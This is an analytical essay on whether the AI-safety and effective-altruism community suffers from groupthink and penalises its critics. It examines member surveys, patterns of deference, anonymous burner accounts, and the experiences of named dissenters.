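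The harm also depends on where else a person can find work or funding. METR could lose every government contact and still ask the movement's donors for money. Burns and Coxon have skills that many employers want. A researcher who doubts the community's assumptions has far fewer options, so a mild snub from one funder could damage their work more than a hostile slogan from the Pentagon damages a safety researcher's.

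Outside attacks could also make the community less tolerant of disagreement among its members. When the movement's enemies were mostly academics and journalists, Cremer and Kemp already worried about how effective altruists would react to Torres's name. Its enemies now include the Defense Department, and opponents are collecting gigabytes of its old writings to find quotations. A member who doubts the case for AI risk might reasonably hesitate to say so on a public forum. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that he saw the scrutiny as a reason to open up and explain the movement better. That will be easier for him than for a junior researcher whose awkward forum post could be quoted in the next memo.

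## What surveys show about agreement inside the community

Surveys can pick up disagreement that public forums miss, because researchers who would never post their doubts might still report them on an anonymous form. But surveys include only people who are willing to answer.

The simplest way to measure agreement is to see how far apart members' answers are. But answers that vary within a group can still all fall at one end of the range of informed opinion, so it also helps to ask outsiders similar questions. Researchers can also ask members what they think *other members* believe and compare those guesses with the real answers. Members who guess badly may think the group is united when it isn't.

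### Fifty-nine people at a summit

The Summit on Existential Security is a small, invitation-only meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leading people in the field. In February 2026 the organisers surveyed that year's attendees, and 59 of them agreed to have their answers published.

The organisers asked how likely humanity was to go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100. The median answer was 25%, but people disagreed widely. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the middle half lay between 14% and 50%. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 24 percentage points, compared with about 29 if people had picked numbers at random between 0 and 100.

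Attendees agreed more closely on when AGI would arrive. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median attendee gave it an even chance of arriving by 2033. The middle half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and all of them fell between 2027 and 2045.

The attendees' risk estimates, like those of Open Philanthropy's contest judges, vary widely but go no lower than about 5%. The odds of disaster implied by an answer of 95% are 361 times those implied by 5%, yet people who give either answer think the danger is large enough to spend a career on. By contrast, some participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise, put the chance of extinction from AI below one in a million.

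Comments from two attendees point to another assumption. They wrote that they would not count it as disempowerment if humans gave way to successors who kept human values or preferences. Cremer and Kemp would recognise this as transhumanist, and many people outside the community might call such a future a catastrophe. But these are only two comments, and the organisers didn't ask everyone about it.

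The attendees' priorities were less predictable. Of the 59, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. As a group, the attendees leaned slightly towards spending less on the field's traditional worry, a takeover by misaligned AI, though this lean came almost entirely from those who expected AGI after 2032. When they chose up to three areas that needed significantly more money or staff, only 15% included technical safety research.

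One forum user thought the organisers had manufactured some of this agreement. The organisers invited people partly for holding views common in effective altruism and at two shared offices, in Berkeley and Oxford. They then recommended memos in which prominent members argued for more attention to human takeovers, polled the attendees, and presented the results as the opinion of "leaders and key thinkers". The user guessed that the invited group represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

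An organiser replied that a summit on existential risk will naturally attract people who worry about it. The organiser added that attendees' votes had soon decided which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading any, though the organiser didn't have full data on this. Another user listed five schools of thought that the critic might have had in mind, including academic machine learning and the campaign to pause AI. An attendee thought about half were decently represented.

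The organisers could test the complaint about the memos by comparing early answers with late ones. If the late answers were no different, the reading list probably had little effect. The invitations would still be a problem because they selected who took part, and this survey can't show how those people came to their views. It also can't detect pressure, since nobody gave both a signed and an anonymous answer.

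### How much depends on who is asked

Two surveys from 2021 show how much the choice of respondents and wording can change a result. Both went to researchers at organisations working on AI risk, and several organisations were on both lists. In one, the median estimate was 30% for the risk of losing most of the future's value because AI systems didn't do what their makers or users intended. In the other, the median was 10% for the risk of any existential catastrophe due to AI, including deliberate misuse, although the estimate for this broader risk should have been at least as high.

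Among respondents who named an employer, about 19% worked at MIRI in the first survey and 2% in the second. MIRI's staff are unusually pessimistic. The second survey also offered fourteen answers below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low estimates seem more normal.

A member can evidently feel pressure to sound *less* worried than they are, at least in front of outsiders. Critics of the community rarely mention this kind of pressure. Someone who discussed these results had felt uneasy about giving a high estimate in an earlier survey, even though they believed it was anonymous, because it might make them or the community look weird. They gave their real number anyway, but they had noticed their estimates drifting downwards in conversation with people who might find high numbers off-putting.

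The results of a more recent set of polls also depend heavily on who took part. In 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, put 14 statements about alignment to a panel of 14 researchers. It then put the same statements and one more to users of the EA Forum, who cast 1,444 votes. Answers were on a scale from −5 (strong disagreement) to +5 (strong agreement).

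One statement was that work on "s-risks" (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) matters more at the margin than work on existential risks. The panel leaned in favour by 1.2 points and the forum leaned against by the same amount. The panel's standard deviation was 3.2, about what it would be if all eleven possible answers were equally popular. Forum users were almost as divided on whether AI safety researchers neglect the suffering of animals and other non-humans.

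However, the panel is a poor guide to how alignment researchers are divided. One reader counted about five members who worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, and at least two more with an unusual focus on suffering. CaML accepted the point. The panel answered in private, while forum users could explain themselves in public, but comparing the two groups doesn't help to detect pressure because they were different people.

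Vague wording makes the disagreement harder to interpret, because people who agreed on every fact could have voted on opposite sides. When CaML invited votes, one user replied that their answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions. "Post-AGI", for example, could describe the present or a time that never comes. Some respondents took "neglected" to mean neglected compared with the moral stakes, while others took it to mean neglected compared with what most people care about.

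### Insiders and outsiders

The largest comparison group is the 2,778 researchers from six leading AI conferences and journals whom AI Impacts surveyed in October 2023. The middle half of their median dates for when machines would be able to do all human jobs ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The middle half of the summit attendees' dates covered five years.

Factors other than conformity explain part of the difference. The summit's survey came more than two years later, after rapid progress in AI, and 90% of jobs is an easier target than all of them. People who expect AGI in the distant future also have less reason to become leaders in AI safety, so selection would narrow the range of forecasts even if everyone thought independently.

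The same survey contains evidence for the defenders. AI Impacts had asked mostly identical questions fourteen months earlier, and in that time researchers' forecasts for human-level AI had moved one to five decades earlier, depending on the question. Most of these researchers don't rely on the community for money or friends. If outsiders come closer to the community's views as AI improves, at least some of the agreement about dates probably comes from the evidence.

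In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always switch off a badly behaved system. The other saw future AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

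Field asked respondents whether catastrophic risks are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average response was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. The groups differed much less on whether technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, and 77% of all respondents agreed that they should. An outsider may therefore take the danger seriously and still think the safety community exaggerates it.

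Many of the experts didn't know the community's vocabulary. Field found that 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. People who knew such terms were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", or supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn a bad system off, compared with 41% of the rest.

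Field concluded that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. That may be true, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. These terms also come largely from the safety community's own writing, so knowing them partly reflects time spent around its members. Persuasion, selection and conformity would each produce the same correlation between knowing the terms and worrying about AI.

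An experiment within the survey came closer to separating them. Field randomly gave each person one of four short passages: three warnings about advanced technology and a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Afterwards people were slightly more worried, but the change was too small to attribute to the warnings. Only 87 respondents got that far, about 22 per passage, and a few minutes' reading is a weak test of arguments that members may have spent years on. Still, the result counts slightly against the view that the case for AI risk convinces most intelligent people as soon as they see it.

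We can't conclude much about safety researchers in general from this sample. It included at most ten of them, about 9% of respondents, and most came through a single fellowship in Cambridge that had also funded the study. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and those interested in AI safety were probably more likely to reply.

### Whom members rely on

In late 2022, a post called *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* launched a survey on a habit its author had noticed. People would give a date for advanced AI and, when pressed, explain that it was someone else's. One example was "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines", because she seemed to have thought about the question most. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had written a long report forecasting when transformative AI would arrive.

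In the survey, published in 2023, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong said whom they relied on most, second most and third most for their AI timelines. The top two answers, themselves and Cotra, were each at least twice as common as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano came next. The survey's organisers also grouped people whose views rested on similar assumptions, and put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together in an Open Philanthropy cluster.

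This is the most direct measurement of deference in the community, and it gives evidence both for and against the view that deference is widespread. Many respondents said they thought for themselves, and the rest did not all defer to the same person. But much of their deference went to a handful of people, several of whom had ties to the main funder. Deference may also be more common than reported, because members admire independent thinking and some may have called a borrowed view their own. One organiser also suspected that some of the less popular experts were relying on the popular ones.

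An outsider can learn less from a survey of insiders when the insiders rely on the same sources. If *n* people make estimates, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, their average is only as reliable as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. For 59 people, that is about nine independent estimates if the correlation is 0.1, and about two if it is 0.5. Nobody knows the real correlation among the summit's attendees, but it is unlikely to be zero among people who read the same reports.

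Deference can't fully explain people's views, because they still have to choose whom to trust. A respondent who followed Yudkowsky would have been much more pessimistic than one who followed Karnofsky. The survey can't show whether anyone deferred out of fear, because the organisers didn't ask what would have happened to someone who openly rejected Cotra's forecast.

### What members think other members think

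In early 2024 AE Studio, a for-profit company that does some alignment research, ran separate surveys of about 250 effective altruists and about 125 alignment researchers. The most useful results in its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* come from paired questions. People first said how much they agreed with a statement, such as that longtermist causes should be effective altruism's main focus, and later said how much they thought the community as a whole agreed with it.

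| Topic | What respondents thought | What they expected the community to think |
|---|---|---|
| AI and existential risk as promising causes (effective altruists, scale of 1 to 5) | 3.84 on average | 4.43 on average |
| Longtermist causes should be the main focus (effective altruists) | About 25% agreed | Over 40% would agree |
| The movement's shift towards longtermism was good (effective altruists) | Leaned slightly against | Would lean in favour |
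| AGI will arrive within five years (alignment researchers) | Most did not expect it | Most would expect it |
| Safety research and making AI more capable are incompatible (alignment researchers) | Leaned against | Would lean in favour |

Effective altruists also overestimated how much the community valued high intelligence, by a factor of about 2.5, and underestimated how much it valued hard work and getting on with people. Cremer claims that junior members keep quiet for fear of looking slow. If AE Studio is right, most of their colleagues judge them less strictly than they fear.

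Social scientists call this kind of mistake pluralistic ignorance, and it can keep people silent without anyone punishing them. Suppose 55 of a movement's 100 members privately doubt that AI should be its main priority. Each would say so if they thought at least 40 people agreed, but they all believe only 25 do. Nobody speaks, and everyone takes this as proof that doubters are rare. A funder's promise not to punish critics would not help, because none of them fears the funder. Publishing the results of an anonymous poll might get them to speak, since each would learn that 54 others share their doubt.

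AE Studio measured mistaken beliefs about what others in the community think, but it didn't ask whether people had held back their own opinions, and plenty of effective altruists criticise longtermism in public. Alignment researchers also predicted their colleagues' views accurately on some subjects, such as which lines of research were most promising.

Comparing members' predictions with their own views can also produce a gap when every prediction is correct. If 60 of 100 members agree with a statement and everyone knows this, all 100 will predict that the community leans towards agreeing, though only 60 agree. This could explain part of the smaller gaps, but not the result on the shift to longtermism, where members expected the community to lean one way and it leaned the other.

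Another difficulty is that AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers separately and meant its survey of effective altruists for people who didn't do technical alignment work, but still asked them what the whole movement thought. Leaving out some of the people most worried about AI would make an accurate guess about the movement look too high.

Researchers at Rethink Priorities, which runs a much larger survey of effective altruists, objected to AE Studio's finding that members rated AI risk below global health and animal welfare. In their own data, the most involved members gave AI risk especially high priority. They also thought the word "promising" was ambiguous, because someone might call a small, new cause promising but still want more money to go to a large, established one. AE Studio answered that its respondents all spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause, and that the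 two surveys asked different questions, so their results could differ without either being wrong.

People disputed the alignment sample too. One researcher had given up halfway through because the survey was too long, and expected those who finished it to be mostly junior. AE Studio donated $40 for each eligible response, and another person said they had taken part mainly to get that money to AI Safety Camp, a training programme short of funds. They weren't sure they counted as an alignment researcher. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work, that 18% helped lead an organisation, and that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research had answered. Those figures make the sample look respectable, but because people volunteered through public posts, nobody can say how closely it matched the field.

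Alignment researchers overestimated how many of their colleagues expected AGI soon. This is probably the most trustworthy example of pluralistic ignorance here, since they were guessing about a group that the survey was designed to cover. AE Studio suggested that effective altruists had mistaken the priorities of big funders for everyone's. Alignment researchers may have made a similar mistake about AGI dates, if the people who expect AGI soonest write about it most.

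### Who the members are

The EA Survey, which Rethink Priorities has run for years, is the best source on how the movement has changed. Its 2024 edition had 2,078 respondents. About 69% were men, 75% were white, and the median age was 31. 70% placed themselves on the political left and 4.5% on the right. AE Studio found even fewer conservatives, two among the effective altruists it surveyed and four among the alignment researchers. Its alignment sample had almost nine men for every woman.

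Selection is the most likely explanation for most of this. Joining a movement doesn't change anyone's sex, and few people think effective altruism turns conservatives into progressives. Most conservatives probably never joined, though some may have felt unwelcome. People also seem to arrive with many of their general beliefs. According to *EA survey cause prioritization*, respondents strongly tended to say that effective altruism's abstract ideas had mattered more than particular causes in getting them involved. They were recalling this years later, but their answers fit the defenders' claim that the people who joined already agreed.

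The 2024 data also partly test Cremer and Kemp's claim that a single worldview dominates. Rethink Priorities asked people whether they agreed that our effect on the very long-run future is the most important consideration in doing good. The average answer was neutral, but one group tended to agree and another tended to disagree. Respondents also tended to disagree that most of the future's expected value lies in the experiences of digital minds or other non-biological beings. The average effective altruist therefore does not believe in the techno-utopian approach.

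But Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that people who accepted longtermism, digital minds and bets with a small chance of a huge payoff also tended to give AI risk a higher priority and to be less willing to defer to mainstream experts. Part of the movement thus holds roughly the combination of beliefs that Cremer and Kemp described. This combination may be more common among people who specialise in existential risk, but the EA Survey doesn't report on them separately.

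More engaged members care more about AI. Members who called themselves highly engaged wanted 39% of the movement's resources to go to longtermist causes, compared with 30% for the less engaged. Time spent in the movement may make people more concerned about AI. But people who already worry about AI will also find more jobs and like-minded colleagues there, and so become more engaged.

### Who is happy, and who leaves

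In 2024, members rated their satisfaction with the community at 7.1 out of 10 on average, almost the same as in 2022. People who had just joined gave it 7.6, while those who had joined before 2010 gave it 6.3.

Sleegers and Moss found in *EA Survey 2022* that members who favoured longtermist causes over more immediate ones were happier with the community (a correlation of 0.25) and more likely to expect to stay (0.29). Both results held after controlling for age, gender and how involved people were. The relationships are modest, each accounting for less than a tenth of the variation in people's answers.

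Even a small difference in who stays each year can change a group's makeup. Suppose a group starts with equal numbers of longtermists and others, and each year 90% of the longtermists stay but only 85% of the others. After ten years, longtermists will make up 64% of the original members who remain. But the 2024 survey found less evidence of such a difference. Longtermists were still more satisfied, but people's views on AI risk made little difference to whether they expected to stay.

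*Updates on community health survey results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reports a follow-up survey that let 398 people explain in their own words why they might be dissatisfied with the community. Of the 304 who did, 22% named the choice of causes as a very important reason, 20% leadership, 19% diversity and inclusion, 18% scandals and 16% too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism. Complaints about how the community thinks, including groupthink and undue deference, were counted separately, and fewer people gave them as a very important reason. Critics may reply that groupthink is hard for members to notice.

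The same survey contains evidence of members holding back. Moss and colleagues found that 31% had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas, and that 15% had temporarily stopped promoting it at all. They asked because of the FTX scandal, so members were probably holding back from outsiders. The figures show that many members will change what they say to protect a reputation. They don't show whether members hide doubts from each other, which studies of self-censorship would have to ask about directly.

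Most of the evidence about people who have left is second-hand. In the 2019 EA Survey, 27% of respondents knew someone who had drifted away. The reasons they gave most often were a lack of interest in effective altruism (31%), bad experiences with other members (30%) and a lack of opportunities to put its ideas into practice (28%). *Retention in EA* (2021) draws on interviews with about 20 people who knew the subject well, mostly organisers of local groups. They blamed burnout, major events such as having a child, being unable to contribute, and "lack of cultural fit or interpersonal conflict".

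That last phrase could describe someone who found the meetings dull, or someone who kept questioning the case for AI risk until people stopped inviting them.

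## Whether critics of the existential-risk community pay a price

People who stop getting invitations rarely learn why, so a critic can fear a penalty that never comes or be penalised without noticing. Whether critics are afraid, whether fear keeps them quiet, and whether anyone penalises them are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence.

### Who is afraid of whom

Ozzie Gooen, who helped review the movement's proposed reforms, wrote about the fear of criticizing others in his 2023 essay *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA*. He relied mostly on his own experience and on complaints he had heard. He found people most nervous about criticizing funders and top leaders. There are only a few funders and they seem to think alike, so upsetting one can feel like "a lifetime ban" from nearly all the movement's senior jobs. Gooen has made some grants himself and knows many of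 the funders personally, but they still make him very nervous.

People can have good reason to keep quiet even when punishment is unlikely. Gooen imagines an employee deciding whether to criticise a friendly manager, with a 3% chance that the manager would resent it. If resentment would cost her a job paying $80,000 a year, her expected loss is $2,400 in the first year alone. Most of the benefit of her criticism would go to other people, so she may sensibly say nothing.

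Gooen thinks leaders are nervous too. Funders rarely criticise an organisation in public, partly because that looks like bullying, but they can quietly decline to fund it.

Another critic, a philosopher, replied that he found criticising the movement stressful and often unpleasant, although people might think he enjoys it. He also said he speaks to many people who find longtermism implausible but decide it isn't smart to say so. This is some of the most direct testimony that people keep quiet about their doubts over a central belief, but it is second-hand and he gave no numbers.

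In early 2024 the forum post *How much pressure do you feel against externally expressing* asked people how much pressure they felt not to contradict their manager or organisation in public. Twelve people answered, and five chose "extreme", the highest of five levels. But three of those five worked outside effective altruism, as a British civil servant, a lawyer and a call-centre operator, and the other two gave no details. The three respondents who named an effective altruist organisation reported mild pressure or none. Twelve volunteers can't represent the community, but their answers suggest that people feel at least as much pressure from ordinary employers as from effective altruist ones.

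### Measuring silence

The simplest way to measure self-censorship is to ask people whether they hold back, since counting critical posts misses the ones people decided not to write. When the free-speech group FIRE surveyed more than 6,000 American academics in 2024, 35% said they had recently toned down something they had written for fear of controversy. The psychologist Cory Clark and colleagues had earlier surveyed 470 American psychology professors about taboo conclusions in their field, and almost all worried about social penalties for saying what they believed. Tenured professors, who are hard to dismiss, reported as much self-censorship as those without tenure.

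Academics therefore often hold back their views even where no single funder dominates, and job security doesn't seem to prevent this. If a third of existential-risk researchers said they toned down their writing, that would be roughly normal for academics. It could still do unusual harm if they were hiding doubts about AI risk, because their colleagues would get a false picture of the evidence, whereas a chemist who hides an opinion about immigration doesn't make chemistry worse.

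The movement's own surveys record a lot of private criticism. In *Updates on community health survey results*, 46% of respondents wanted the community to change more than it already had after the FTX collapse, and 41% thought it had a "vacuum of leadership". We can't tell from these figures how many had said so to anyone who could act on it.

A frightened person may also answer a direct question falsely. Researchers can detect this by comparing signed answers from one randomly chosen group with anonymous answers from another, but anonymous answers can be unreliable too. In 2019 a forum user invited members to anonymously submit opinions they would be reluctant to express in front of their peers, and received more than 100 answers. One respondent wrote that the Centre for Effective Altruism had done more harm than good, and a member of the Centre's staff replied that they would really like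 to hear more. But some answers were personal attacks or looked like trolling, a few people seemed to have answered more than once, and readers pointed out that many of the opinions were already commonly debated.

In a list experiment, even the researcher can't tell which participants agreed with a sensitive statement. Half the participants see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have hidden a doubt about AI risk because I feared the consequences". If the first group's average is 2.0 and the second's is 2.3, about 30% of people have hidden a doubt for that reason.

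However, the harmless statements add a lot of noise. If people's totals typically vary by about one statement, an estimate of 30% from an experiment with 400 participants would have a margin of error of 20 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 6,000 people, nearly three times as many as answered the 2024 EA Survey. Comparing signed and anonymous answers is more practical for a community this small.

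Nobody seems to have run either experiment on existential-risk researchers. The Institute for Classical Dialogue, in *“Prestige Tax”*, asked junior and mid-level staff at AI safety organisations to say anonymously what they withhold from senior colleagues and why. The survey allowed for innocent reasons, such as not wanting to waste a senior person's time. But a survey advertised as being about silence will probably attract people who feel silenced.

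### What burner accounts prove

Some critics post anonymously from burner accounts, which they create for a few posts and then abandon. *The Ethics of Posting*, a 2023 guide, distinguishes burners from real names and lasting pseudonyms. Someone who posts under their real name risks their reputation if they are wrong, and even a pseudonym can lose the respect it has built up over the years, but a burner has no reputation to lose.

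In February 2023, *The number of burner accounts is too damn high* treated anonymous accounts as a sign that the community was failing at something. One reader suspected instead that a rumour was feeding itself, because some people say critics get punished, others post anonymously to be safe, and everyone then takes the anonymous posts as proof of punishment. Another thought people exaggerate their fear of losing work because it sounds more respectable than fear of embarrassment. A third, who was using a burner account at the time, said they were hiding from journalists, did not fear other effective altruists, and made the same points openly at their local group.

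Readers who asked for examples of people losing opportunities over forum posts got very few. Someone mentioned a quarrel over an animal charity, but the participants disagreed about what had happened. Someone else had heard of an applicant an organisation had rejected for not being a longtermist, apparently after reading their public writing, but the story came only from the applicant. By contrast, one member who had criticised about ten of the movement's organisations by name guessed that they had personally benefited overall. An employee of Rethink Priorities said that it ignored candidates' forum history and relied mainly on test tasks.

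Readers also gave reasons to take the fear seriously. The Centre for Effective Altruism once considered scoring conference applicants. By one account, the proposal gave low scores to those working on poverty or climate change, and the highest to those working on AI or at the movement's own organisations. The Centre dropped the idea, which judged people's careers more than their opinions. Still, someone who knew about it might understandably worry about what records are kept on them.

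One participant had noticed that some effective altruists, including senior ones, ruled out working with people who didn't seem motivated enough by existential risk, without ever asking them. Such rejections are hard to detect, because the person rejected would never know that their views had lost them an opportunity, and might not even think of themselves as a critic.

The reply *Why People Use Burner Accounts* came from someone whose employer depended on Open Philanthropy. The writer said that even a 1% chance of being blacklisted made questioning a grant too risky, and alleged that some groups in the San Francisco area kept blacklists. They also complained that people used "not truth-seeking" as a respectable way to say they disliked someone. When the writer asked what the phrase meant in a particular case, they got no clear answer about half the time.

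The post didn't name anyone who kept a blacklist, so readers could not check that claim. They could check its claim that a conference called Future Forum had spent money before asking funders for it. The lead organiser replied with the times of three approval emails, the last from 18 July 2022, more than two weeks before the conference opened. A second organiser confirmed this, and the writer retracted the claim. One mistake doesn't show that the rest of the post was false. But if the organiser had made such a mistake under his own name, people would have remembered it the next time he applied for money, while the owner of the burner account could abandon the account.

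Burner accounts are thus good evidence that some people are afraid, but poor evidence that their fear is justified. Holden Karnofsky wrote that he tries not to think worse of people for honestly stating a view, though he does if they mislead others. One reader said such promises mean little because powerful people have often broken them.

### Do people expect too much backlash?

People can sincerely fear a social backlash for changing their views and still overestimate it. *Overestimating the Social Costs of Political Belief Change* (Spelman, Elnakouri and colleagues, 2025) compared the reactions that American Democrats and Republicans expected from their own side with the reactions they actually got, across ten studies with 4,535 participants in total.

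In the first, 500 people considered abortion, immigration or gun control. Half imagined switching to the other party's position and predicted how harshly a fellow party member would reject them. The other half said how they would treat a party member who had switched, and their answers were less harsh than the first half had predicted.

People might have overstated their own tolerance, so the second study in *People consistently overestimate the social backlash of changing their political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) tested how they acted. In it, 278 people chatted anonymously in pairs by text. One person in each pair then learned that the other had moved slightly away from the party's view, and could replace them with a new partner for the next task. The people who had moved expected to be replaced 18.7% of the time, but were replaced 7.9% of the time. They also expected their partners to keep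 more money in a sharing game than the partners did.

Two other studies used real changes of mind. In one, writing an essay for the opposing side shifted the opinions of 147 people, who also overestimated the backlash. Across all ten studies, the gap between expected and actual rejection averaged 0.87 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large. If answers follow a bell curve, the average expected reaction was harsher than about 81% of the reactions people reported.

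Spelman and colleagues think the cause is a fear of looking disloyal. In their final study, of 620 people who had recently changed their minds, some listed three things they had done for their party and others listed three things they had done against it. Those who recalled their loyalty expected less rejection. The study seems to have had no group with a neutral task, so the difference may have arisen because recalling disloyalty made people more anxious, not because recalling loyalty calmed them. The critics who fill their forum posts with reassurances may be trying to calm themselves as well as their readers.

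A related study, *Harm Hypervigilance in Public Reactions to Scientific Evidence* (2023), suggests that people are also too pessimistic about how others respond to research. Clark, Graso and colleagues showed 1,865 Americans six controversial findings. Participants consistently overestimated how many others would support harmful responses, such as discouraging young women from seeking female mentors, even when they could earn money for accurate guesses.

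These results make it likely that some critics of the existential-risk community expect too much hostility. But Spelman and colleagues mostly studied pairs of strangers who would never meet again, and no participant controlled another's income. A researcher with one funder is in a different position. Suppose each funder has a 7.9% chance of rejecting someone over an opinion, the figure from the chat experiment. A researcher who could go to three funders that decide independently would be rejected by all of them about one time in 2,000. With only one funder, equally tolerant, she would lose her funding about one time in 13.

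Critics also have less to fear if they can find work elsewhere. *Speak the truth even if your voice trembles* was written by a software engineer who had moved into the movement's work in mid-career. The engineer thought the worst result of annoying everyone who mattered would be a return to an ordinary engineering job, and admitted that this might be why other people's silence was surprising. A specialist in the ethics of digital minds would have fewer other jobs to turn to.

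### Critics who gave their names

In 2021 Émile Torres wrote in a magazine that many people had come forward with stories of being "intimidated, silenced, or 'canceled'" by the community. Someone shared the piece with members in a forum post titled *Phil Torres’ article*, which uses Torres's earlier first name. The poster said the claim didn't match their own experience.

In November 2022 someone calling himself Mark Fuentes published a long dossier accusing Torres of harassment, using fake accounts and misrepresenting longtermist philosophers. An anonymous member later reposted it on the EA Forum as *Emile P. Torres's history of dishonesty and harassment*. The main harassment allegations are that Torres targeted two writers outside the existential-risk community in 2018, years before Torres's best-known attacks on longtermism. In *The “Mark Fuentes” Article Is Libelous*, Torres denies harassing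 anyone, says the dossier rearranges old screenshots and leaves out context, and reports threats of physical violence from an anonymous account. Torres also tries to identify Fuentes, but the evidence is circumstantial.

One forum user found the dossier helpful at first but came to believe that Fuentes, who claimed only loose ties to effective altruism, was probably hiding a long history in it. Another thought effective altruists had been too quick to dismiss outsiders, and said they would be more careful about insiders whom everyone praised, like Sam Bankman-Fried.

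Torres has also claimed that Cremer and Kemp were told to remove Torres from the paper that became *Democratising Risk*. Cremer did not remember being told this, but said someone might have spoken to Kemp.

The community is hostile to Torres, but Torres's opinions, combative style and alleged conduct could each have caused this, and we can't say how much each contributed. Someone who believes the allegations has a reason to avoid Torres whatever they think of longtermism. But people may also find an anonymous dossier easier to believe because it attacks an opponent. None of these reasons would excuse threats of violence, if anyone in the community made them.

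The philosopher David Thorstad has fared much better. He was working at Oxford when he started a blog, then called Ineffective Altruism, about his doubts about effective altruism. In *New blog*, he mentioned that he had already won prizes for a post on the EA Forum. In a 2023 comment, written while he was at one of the movement's conferences, he said he was continually surprised by how receptive effective altruists were to his criticism. They regularly invited him to speak, and he had found them more tolerant of critics than many other communities he belonged to.

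Thorstad said he had been frightened at times, and couldn't claim that he never had to change how he spoke to get a hearing. But his career has continued. A later episode of the podcast Bio(un)ethical, *David Thorstad*, introduces him as an assistant professor at Vanderbilt University and a senior affiliate of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre that did much of the academic work on longtermism.

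Thorstad's case is strong evidence that someone can reject the community's main conclusions and stay welcome, since he argues that its members overestimate existential risk. However, he writes in the careful, technical style they like best, and a university employs him, so we can't tell from his case how an angrier critic, or one with a less secure job, would fare.

Other dissenters accept that AI is dangerous but disagree about what to do. Holly Elmore, a biologist, left a research job at Rethink Priorities in 2023 to campaign for a pause in AI development, and went on to lead PauseAI US. At the time, many safety researchers preferred to work with AI companies or quietly advise governments. Elmore has said that she lost friends and support in the community because of her campaigning. Members who disagree with her tend to object to how she talks about people at AI companies, or doubt that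 protests help.

A forum user reported hearing complaints that Open Philanthropy had made public campaigning harder because people feared the effect on Anthropic, and another user asked for specific examples. A funder that thinks protests will backfire can legitimately decline to fund them, and Jaan Tallinn's fund did support groups that worked with a worried public. Wanting to slow AI down has also become far more respectable, since 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for something like it in 2026. The idea evidently did not stay unacceptable for long, so any lasting coldness towards Elmore is more likely to come from her tactics and manner than from the idea itself.

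Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil dissented by favoring faster automation, which they think will do enormous good. They had worked at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI and had received money from Open Philanthropy. In April 2025 they launched Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Angry members of the community accused them of using knowledge gained with a safety-minded donor's money to speed up AI. Prominent technology investors backed the founders.

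They lost goodwill but not their livelihoods. The anger seems to have been mostly about what they did, since similar opinions had circulated on the EA Forum without much trouble. One user there said that the benefits of faster AI could justify some extra existential risk, and that humans losing control didn't bother them much. This user didn't feel unfairly maligned or censored, but complained that people had largely ignored their arguments.

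Employers can react more sharply than funders. Saulius Šimčikas, who studied wild animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, told Open Philanthropy in an email that he didn't think the field deserved many researchers. By his account, managers told him off for it. One of the organisation's leaders later explained publicly how it handles controversial information. *How much pressure do you feel against externally expressing* describes the incident, but its author had a milder experience at ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He had publicly questioned how much good such work did. He thought his manager would have preferred him not to, but he had no trouble renewing his contract.

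Šimčikas was discussing animals, not existential risk, and his managers may have cared more about their income than about his opinion. Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, said he could easily tell a researcher's view from their organisation's. If other funders can do the same, employers have less to fear from candid staff than they think.

### The cases nobody hears about

These people are not a fair sample of dissenters, since we know about them only because they spoke up and someone wrote about what happened. Suppose 200 researchers have serious doubts about the community's views. Half say so, and 10 of them suffer for it. Of those 10, eight publish their stories, because they are angry or want to warn others. Of the 90 who had no trouble, only three mention it. A reader would find eleven stories, eight of them bad, and might conclude that nearly three-quarters of critics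 suffer for speaking up, when only one in ten of those who spoke did.

But that figure is also misleading if the 100 who stayed silent had more to lose. Perhaps they had shorter contracts or worked for more nervous employers. If 40 of them would have suffered for speaking, the risk across all 200 is one in four. Nobody can see this risk by looking at the careers of people who spoke, because the people most likely to be hurt stayed silent.

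Gooen describes several group houses he knew that had policies asking victims of sexual abuse to come forward. Few did, so people in many of the houses assumed that all was well. He later learned of serious incidents. Some victims had stayed silent because they didn't trust the people running the house. He recommends asking the people with the most to lose how safe they feel, rather than asking leaders how open they are.

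To find out what happens to critics, a researcher would need a list of dissenters chosen without regard to what later happened to them. One could take everyone who posted a serious criticism in a given year and compare their later grants and jobs with those of similar members who posted something uncontroversial. That would leave out people who never posted, so the researcher would also need an anonymous survey that included people who had left the community.

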